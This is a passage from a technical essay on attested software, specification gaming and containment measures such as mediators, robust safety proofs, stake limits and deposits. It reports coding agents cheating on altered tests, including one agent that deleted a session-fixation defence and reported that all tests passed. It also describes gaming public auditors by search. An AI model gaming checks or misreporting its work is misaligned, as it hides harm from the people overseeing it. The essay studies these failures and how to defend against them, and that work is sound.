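| Copy an implementation from the specification | Mark parts of the specification as unavailable to running code, which helps only partly |
| Open a comment in one block and close it in another, so that the specification between them disappears | Watch for it (no model did this) |

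Rules about what a model may write can stop the first, second and fourth methods, which tamper with the check, but they can't stop a model from meeting a weak specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. They regard these as valid tasks that differ from the ones they intended, and say the models correctly gave trivial solutions to weak specifications.

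That seems fair, because the models in their main experiments had no English description or other statement of the purpose. Tan's model had an English description, but the reward didn't depend on it.

### Coding agents and impossible tests

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart effects out of its analysis because the models it studied weren't capable enough to actively manipulate a proxy. It correctly warned that this might change. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, now sometimes rewrite the tests meant to judge their work.

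*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures specification gaming by altering the tests for a programming task so that they contradict its description. An agent that follows the description fails the tests, so any agent that passes has departed from the description. On altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54.0% of the time, even with prompts worded to discourage it. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated less on shorter, self-contained problems.

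In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) report a cheating rate of 81% on SWE-bench for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They made their own altered tests in the same style, so the difference between 54% and 81% doesn't measure a trend. Neither figure is the rate of cheating in ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass the tests by doing the task properly.

One of their examples shows how much harm a passing result can conceal. An agent had to preserve a defence against session fixation, an attack in which someone plants a known session number in a victim's browser and later uses it to enter the victim's account. The defence replaces that number with a new one. One test had been altered so that it could pass only without the defence, so the agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

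### Proving that a task is broken

SpecGuard, the system that Biyani and Dvijotham built, looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work. It uses a language model in three separate roles:

1. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean.
2. Another translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third connects the two, so that each test applies to the right part of the specification.

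Lean's kernel then checks a proof that no program $f$ can satisfy both:

$$\neg \exists f:\; \mathrm{Spec}(f) \wedge \mathrm{Test}(f).$$

The first agent must not see the tests, because it might copy their error into the specification. If SpecGuard can't construct a proof, it can still report a conflict it found by running the specification, or return "inconclusive".

Biyani and Dvijotham compared SpecGuard with a simpler method, in which a model judged each task five times and the majority judgment was final. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

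| Result | SpecGuard | Model's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts because it gave inconclusive verdicts on tasks it would otherwise have wrongly cleared, not because it found more conflicts. Someone who also withheld every inconclusive task would stop about 92% of the broken tasks but hold back about 24% of the sound ones.

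SpecGuard also had a Lean proof, which anyone can recheck, for 51.1% of the altered tasks. With Claude Fable 5, it found 72.8% of the conflicts, the highest share among the four models tested. But a proof is reliable only if the translation into Lean is faithful. In a manual audit of 60 certified conflicts, 52 of the translations were faithful, two were weak and six were spurious. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard found nine, eight of them with proofs. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other 12.

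In attestation, the buyer's own description of her purpose would take the place of the task description, and the property would take the place of the tests. SpecGuard could then detect a property that no acceptable program can have:

$$L \cap G = \varnothing.$$

Detecting a conflict between a property and its purpose would be useful, since every program that passed a check for that property would be a bad one. But a faulty property usually admits both good and bad programs. For example, SpecGuard would find no conflict in the rule that no message may equal the reserve price, because honest negotiators can obey it.

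### Gamed code from an honest vendor

Suppose an honest vendor asks a coding agent for a negotiator and tells it to keep working until the program passes the audit and closes as many simulated deals as possible. The audit checks only that no message equals the reserve price. A program that opens at £9,999 passes, and it closes every deal in which the seller would accept that much. The vendor, who has no arrangement with any seller, sees a valid certificate and an excellent success rate. The buyer still overpays, and sellers who deal with the program a few times can work out its rule.

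Specification gaming weakens the assumption that honest suppliers rarely produce harmful programs that pass. In the earlier hypothetical market, 855 honest vendors and 50 malicious ones had certificates, so 5.5% of certified vendors were malicious. If a tenth of the honest vendors' certified programs are harmful because of specification gaming, about 86 more harmful programs have certificates. The chance that a certified program is harmful rises to 15%, and most of the harmful ones come from honest vendors. Checking a vendor's reputation for honesty would do little to reduce the risk from these programs.

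Search that takes little compute also helps dishonest vendors by lowering $c$, the effort needed to find a harmful program that has the property. Because the auditor in Imamura's design is public, the vendor can use its verdict as a reward for a model that searches for such a program. Tan's training run made its 200,000 verifier calls using one machine with eight graphics processors. A few calls to a model can be enough when the gap is easy to find, as in Agrawal's Verus experiment. The search may also find a fault in the checker instead of a gap in the property, which is how the false Collatz proof passed.

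#### What carries over to a dishonest vendor

The boat that went in circles and the rates from training and from impossible tests don't show what share of vendors are malicious. The boat's behavior involved no knowledge of its designers' wishes and no attempt to deceive them, whereas a vendor knows why the buyer wants her reserve price kept secret and can choose a program that looks innocent.

Whether $L \setminus G$ contains a program depends on the property and the purpose, not on how the program was written. If an undirected search finds one, a dishonest vendor can run the same search or copy the result. But a search rewarded for its results in trials is unlikely to produce a backdoor that opens only for a secret signature, because the backdoor would never open during the trials and so would earn no reward. A property that has survived extensive automatic gaming may therefore still fail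 against someone who plans ahead.

Motive matters most once somebody has found the problem. GenProg's users could see the empty lists, and they eventually got working repairs by changing the tests or forbidding certain behaviour. An honest vendor who learns about the £9,999 offers will want to do the same, while a dishonest one will look for another program that passes.

Specification gaming without intent to deceive can be hard to distinguish from intentional deception. A vendor could run a search that rewards programs for both passing the audit and raising the vendor's profits, then deliberately avoid reading the resulting program. The vendor could truthfully deny knowing of any leak. If its contract promises only that it won't knowingly help the seller, the buyer may have no claim, so she should ask for a promise about what the program does.

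## Protection that does not depend on a complete property

A promise about what the program does helps the buyer only if she finds out that the vendor broke it, and a gap in the attested property may never be found. Some protections work even then. The buyer can restrict what the vendor's program can do, prove that her own software is safe whatever the vendor runs, and limit how much she could lose.

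### Letting the program propose but not act

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, propose a way to use device drivers written by a language model that an adversary may have corrupted. A driver is the program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. Its mistakes can be permanent, because nobody can recall a command once a disk has carried it out. A proof would cover only one driver, and developers may want a new one for every machine. In this design the driver therefore never touches the hardware. It proposes commands, and a fixed, hand-written program called the mediator decides whether to carry them out:

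1. The operating system sends the mediator a request, such as writing some data to a disk, and the mediator passes it to the driver.
2. The driver looks up the facts that the specification lets it see, such as which places in the disk's queue are free. It also receives a token that it can't forge, which ties the lookup to this request and soon expires.
3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
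4. The mediator checks that the token is current and unused. It compares the fixed parts of the command with its own copy of the request, and checks that anything the driver may choose is among the permitted choices.
5. If the command passes, the mediator carries it out, reads the result from the hardware and reports it to the operating system. Otherwise nothing reaches the disk.

Suppose the operating system requests a write of eight blocks of data starting at block 100, but the driver submits a command to start at block 200, which would overwrite something else. The hardware that controls the disk's access to memory would allow this because the data come from the right area of memory. A monitor that checks only whether commands are legal would also allow it because block 200 exists. Testers may never have tried that address. The mediator compares the command with the original request and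 rejects it because the starting blocks differ.

The check applies to the command, not the code that produced it, so it still works if the code contains an unverified wrapper, comes with a false proof or changes after the audit.

The van's buyer could use the same arrangement to keep her reserve price from the vendor's program. A mediator written by someone she trusts would hold the reserve, and the program would propose offers using only the van's estimated value and the seller's messages. The program could then no longer open at 80% of the reserve. The mediator would send any offer up to £10,000 and end the negotiation at the first one above it. If the mediator instead refused that offer and let the program try again, the program could find the limit within 14 proposals by halving the range each time.

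An honest program would lose some deals by proposing too much. A dishonest one could still offer £9,900 for a van worth £8,000, because the mediator permits every offer below the reserve.

### Which effects a mediator can check

Hu and colleagues give six conditions for this kind of mediation. The first three depend on the type of effect, and the other three on how engineers build the system.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
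|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | One write to a disk block could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder |
| Observable inputs | The mediator sees everything the rule depends on | Permission to create a folder depends on who is asking, which a block write doesn't show |
| Correlatability | The mediator can group effects into operations and put them in order | Writes from several operations arrive mixed together and unlabelled |
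| Completeness | Every outside change passes through the mediator | The program shares memory with another program and changes it directly |
| Enumerable outcomes | The mediator has a full list of possible results | The hardware returns a result that isn't on the list |
| Explicit durability | Making data survive a crash is a separate command | Survival depends on the order in which writes happen to reach the disk |

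A disk command can satisfy all six, but a file system that the mediator observes only through block writes fails the first three. To interpret those writes, the mediator would have to rebuild much of the file system. Hu and colleagues therefore advise mediating at the level the specification describes, in this case operations on files and folders.

Completeness is the difficult condition to meet for the negotiator, because delays and page faults carry information without passing through the mediator as messages. To address the delays, the mediator can send every offer at a fixed time, as the Ryoan paper suggested. Page faults do less harm if the program doesn't have the reserve price, because it then can't signal it. The mediator has the price and may leak it by accident, but accidental leaks usually reveal much less than deliberate ones.

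Hu and colleagues present a position paper with no implementation, proof or measurements, so how much their design would slow a system is unknown. Their proposed guarantee doesn't cover timing, availability or errors in the specification. A hostile driver can reduce availability by proposing nothing or always choosing the worst permitted option, and the mediator would enforce any errors in the specification along with the rest of it.

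### Whether the mediator only moves the problem

A list of permitted effects is easier to complete than a description of good behaviour. Moving the buyer's problem to the mediator, a smaller program, therefore makes it easier to solve, even if the mediator's specification can also have gaps.

Jia, Sen and colleagues (2015), in *System M*, supply a theoretical basis for the reply. Suppose a program can affect the outside world only by calling the operations $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let $\varphi$ be a condition on the shared state. Their confinement rule is, in simplified form,

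$$\big(\text{every } c_i \text{ preserves } \varphi\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\text{every program confined to } c_1, \dots, c_n \text{ preserves } \varphi\big).$$

The rule holds because the program acts on the shared state only by calling these operations, and none of them breaks $\varphi$. A reviewer has to examine only the $n$ operations, however many programs could call them.

Gaps in the list are also easier to notice than gaps in a property. If the buyer forgets to list a useful action, the mediator blocks it and somebody complains, but a harmful program passes unnoticed when she leaves a requirement out of a property.

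In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) built a system of this type for PocketFlow, a small framework that language models use to carry out tasks. The framework allows four types of action. It may read files only in one folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The proof, written in Dafny, treats the model as a procedure that can return any action, so it covers every sequence of actions a model could choose. Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

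The researchers' experience also supports the objection. They note that a framework with a general command such as "run this code" loses most of the guarantee, because that one entry on the list permits almost anything. In some trials, a language model that could see the framework's code wrote the formal description. When the template didn't suit the program, the model left a field empty. The safety rule about that field then held vacuously, and the description still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks. Their guarantee also excludes timing and side channels.

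The reply is convincing when the effect itself is harmful, such as a write to the wrong block, and much less so when the harm comes from the information that a permitted effect carries. Jia and colleagues met this limit when they verified Memoir, a system that protects the stored data of services such as password managers. Confinement was enough to show that an untrusted service couldn't unlock a protected area of memory. To show that the service didn't leak a secret key, they had to establish that it was identical to a known program and assume that the known program kept the secret. An offer of £8,000 raises the same difficulty, since it is an ordinary offer unless the program derived it from the reserve price. The buyer therefore gains more from withholding the reserve price than from any rule about offers.

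### Proving one's own side safe

The buyer can also prove a property of her own program without examining the vendor's. A program has robust safety if its guarantees hold when it interacts with any other code, including code written to break them. *Cerisier* aims to provide this for a verified component surrounded by hostile code. Because robust safety covers any other code, it covers a deceptive vendor's program, and the buyer doesn't have to estimate how many vendors are malicious or how clever they are.

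#### A currency that outsiders can't inflate

*Robust Safety for Move* (Patrignani and Blackshear, 2021) studies this property in Move, a language for smart contracts. Its example is a currency whose program records the total supply, which must always equal the sum of all the coins. The program's own functions follow this rule, so a proof about the program alone succeeds. But one function gives its caller a writable reference to a coin's value. Another program can use that reference to add 1,000 to the coin, so that the recorded total no longer matches the sum.

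Patrignani and Blackshear combine two tools to prevent this. A prover checks that the program's own functions preserve the rule, and an encapsulator checks that no function exposes a writable reference to anything the rule refers to. They prove that a program that passes both checks is robustly safe if the prover works correctly. They leave showing that the existing Move Prover works correctly to later work.

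The encapsulator analyzed ten projects, with 310 modules and 2,717 functions including dependencies. It took 62 milliseconds in total, compared with about 35 seconds for the prover. It flagged three functions, all false alarms. The tests therefore show that ordinary Move programs can meet the standard with almost no extra checking time, while the evidence that the tool catches real leaks comes from the theorem and the constructed example.

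The buyer could use a payment program that never pays more than £10,000 and pays only when the seller transfers ownership of the van. If the program is robustly safe, no vendor or seller can make it break either rule. Her own developers would write the proof, so nobody would design it to exploit a fault in the checker, and a second, independent checker would be good protection against such faults. But Patrignani and Blackshear's method protects only the conditions the programmer wrote down. It also covers the integrity of data but not its confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop the payment program from revealing the £10,000 limit.

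#### A contract for code that nobody has seen

*Cerisier* extends this approach to attested programs. It models a machine on which code can reach memory only through capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each grant access to a particular area. Its universal contract is a theorem that arbitrary code can't exceed the access it was given or break the conditions the other programs rely on, provided everything the code receives is safe to share.

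In the main example, a client asks untrusted code to run a calculation in an enclave. The enclave's program computes 42 and signs the result with a key that only it can use. The untrusted code starts the enclave and returns its answer, so it could try to substitute another number. The client accepts the answer only if the signature belongs to an enclave with the expected digest. *Cerisier* proves that an accepted answer is always 42, whatever the untrusted code does. The proof uses the contract for the untrusted code and an ordinary proof about the enclave, whose code is known. With a private negotiator, the buyer would need someone else to supply the proof about the enclave, which would again be of a particular property.

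The work comprises about 35,000 lines in the proof checker Rocq. So far it covers attestation between programs on one machine, but not remote attestation, confidentiality, or communication with outside devices. The machine also has to do a slow search of its whole memory whenever an enclave starts, to confirm that no other program has access to the enclave's area.

#### No guarantee of service

The client in *Cerisier* never accepts a wrong answer, but it may never get any answer, because a run can count as safe even if it goes on forever, stops early or fails. A better proof couldn't remove this limit, since "any other code" includes code that does nothing. Robust safety can prevent the buyer from paying without getting the van, but it can't ensure that she gets a good price.

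### Limiting the stake

The buyer can also ask how much she can afford to lose to a vendor that passes every check. In the earlier market of 1,000 vendors, 855 honest ones have certificates, and so do 50 malicious ones if half of the 100 can pass. Let an honest vendor's program be worth 10 to her, and let $L$ be her loss from a malicious one. Dealing with a certified vendor pays on average if

$$855 \times 10 > 50\,L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad L < 171.$$

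If every malicious vendor can pass, the limit falls to $8{,}550/100 = 85.5$. Without any certificate it would be $9{,}000/100 = 90$.

The lower limit is more useful in practice because the buyer rarely knows how many malicious vendors can pass. It assumes that all of them can, so a loss below 85.5 is acceptable whatever the quality of the property. She still needs to estimate how many vendors are malicious. If a dishonest vendor costs her £1,000, an honest program has to save her at least £58 for the deal to be worthwhile at the higher limit, and £117 at the lower one.

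Harm from honest vendors' programs lowers the limit on $L$ further. If half of the malicious vendors pass and specification gaming causes the same loss in a tenth of the honest vendors' certified programs, dealing is worthwhile only while $L$ is below about 57.

According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the ERC-8004 standard for dealings between software agents matches the check to the value at risk, using reputation for small tasks and stronger evidence such as TEE attestation for large ones. This is sensible, but a stronger check can still have a gap. Limiting the value at risk reduces both the possible loss and the reward for finding that gap.

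#### Many small losses at once

A limit on each deal can fail to contain the total exposure when there are many deals. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 automated purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order was within its limit, but the total exposure averaged 2.4 times that daily amount, and with 1,000 agents it was 48 times.

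The proposed remedy is a shared account. Before each order, a trusted program charges the account with a cautious estimate of the loss the company couldn't recover, and refuses the order if the charge would put the account over its limit. When the charges were correct, total losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, only $459,000 got through. Another system stopped all buying once losses reached the limit, but when news of the losses arrived late, the total reached 2.2 times the limit.

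Each charge took 2.6 microseconds on one machine, without the permanent records a real system would need. The greater drawback was lost business, because the account admitted only 14% of the orders that followed the price alert. The method also fails without warning if the charges are too low. At half the correct level, the total exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the alert also made the orders harder to recover than the charges allowed for, the total exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

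A gap in an attested property can cause the same kind of simultaneous loss. A company that buys 200 vans through one certified negotiator could lose £1,000 on every van, because the vendor can use the same program each time. It should therefore charge its account as if all the deals will fail together. It also can't cancel a charge just because the van has arrived, since a leak leaves no obvious sign.

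### What a deposit adds

The vendor can put up a deposit that it loses if someone proves that it did harm. Let $D$ be the deposit and $p$ the chance that the buyer detects the harm, proves it and receives the money. Her average loss to a malicious vendor falls to $L - pD$, so in the market above dealing pays while

$$L < 171 + pD \quad\text{or}\quad L < 85.5 + pD.$$

With a deposit of 100 and an even chance of collecting it, the limits rise to 221 and 135.5.

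A large enough deposit also makes cheating unprofitable. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives the condition for supply chains in which companies sign claims about their goods. If a company gains $g$ from undetected cheating, and detection cancels the gain, the deposit must exceed $g(1-p)/p$. If the company keeps the gain even when caught, it must exceed $g/p$. The table applies both formulas to a vendor that gains £1,000.

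| Chance of detection and proof | Deposit needed if the vendor loses the gain | Deposit needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| 10% | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| 1% | £99,000 | £100,000 |
| 0% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Few honest vendors would lock up £99,000 to help someone buy a used van. The deposit also has to stay locked until any penalty takes effect, because a cheat who can withdraw it first risks nothing. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) illustrates this problem for blockchains.

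#### Harm that never triggers the deposit

Cochinescu's system detects signed claims that contradict each other, such as two different origins for the same batch of goods. It cannot detect a company that lies consistently. The van's vendor would similarly go undetected, because a program that opens at 80% of the reserve never contradicts its certificate.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system that pays compensation for damage by software agents. Before an agent acts, a contract fixes what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage, what evidence counts and how to calculate the payment. The deposit must cover all open claims plus the largest possible payment for the next action. If the action causes damage, the system first attempts the repair, then pays for the remaining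 damage based on signed records.

In tests on a database, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 percentage points compared with permissions and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service with the same payment rules did equally well, so the improvement came from the deposit and the rules, not from the blockchain. The blockchain's role is to ensure payment if the agent's operator refuses to cooperate.

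Recourse doesn't cover leaked data, irreversible transfers or damage to reputation, because nobody can reliably measure or limit these harms in advance. It therefore doesn't cover the leak of a reserve price.

Averaging detection rates across different attacks can hide this problem. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of software agents, uses such an average to set deposits, though it puts the chance of detecting manipulated timing at about zero under its lightest level of checking. If a system catches one attack 80% of the time and another never, the average is 40%, which suggests a deposit of 1.5 times the gain. A deceptive vendor will choose the attack that is never caught, so no deposit will deter it.

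The buyer could raise $p$ with a contract that lets an independent reviewer read the source code after one deal in ten, chosen at random. Imamura's certificates contain a digest of the source code, so the vendor can't later produce a different, innocent version. If the reviewer always recognised the harm, a deposit of just over £9,000 would remove the profit from cheating on any one deal. Honest vendors would have to accept the review and some risk of false accusations.

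### Comparing the costs and the remaining gaps

| Measure | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator for the vendor's program | Writing and trusting the mediator, and losing useful actions that it doesn't permit | Timing and other side channels, harmful choices among permitted effects, and gaps in the mediator's own specification |
| A proof about the buyer's own software | Proof work whenever the software changes, and a language that makes it practical | Secrets that the buyer hands over, poor service and silence |
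| A limit on the stake | Profitable deals that the buyer has to refuse | Every method of cheating, up to the limit |
| A deposit | Money that honest vendors lock up, and the cost of settling disputes | Harm that nobody detects, can prove or can measure |

For the van, withholding the reserve price is probably the best use of the buyer's effort, because it removes the secret that most of the vendor's tricks depend on. The payment program then caps the price at £10,000. Of these measures, only a limit on the stake still helps against a method nobody has thought of, but it requires a known maximum loss. A clinic that hands over patient records has no such maximum, because it can't get the information back. It would do better to send the program to the records, with a mediator controlling everything that comes out, than to rely on a deposit.
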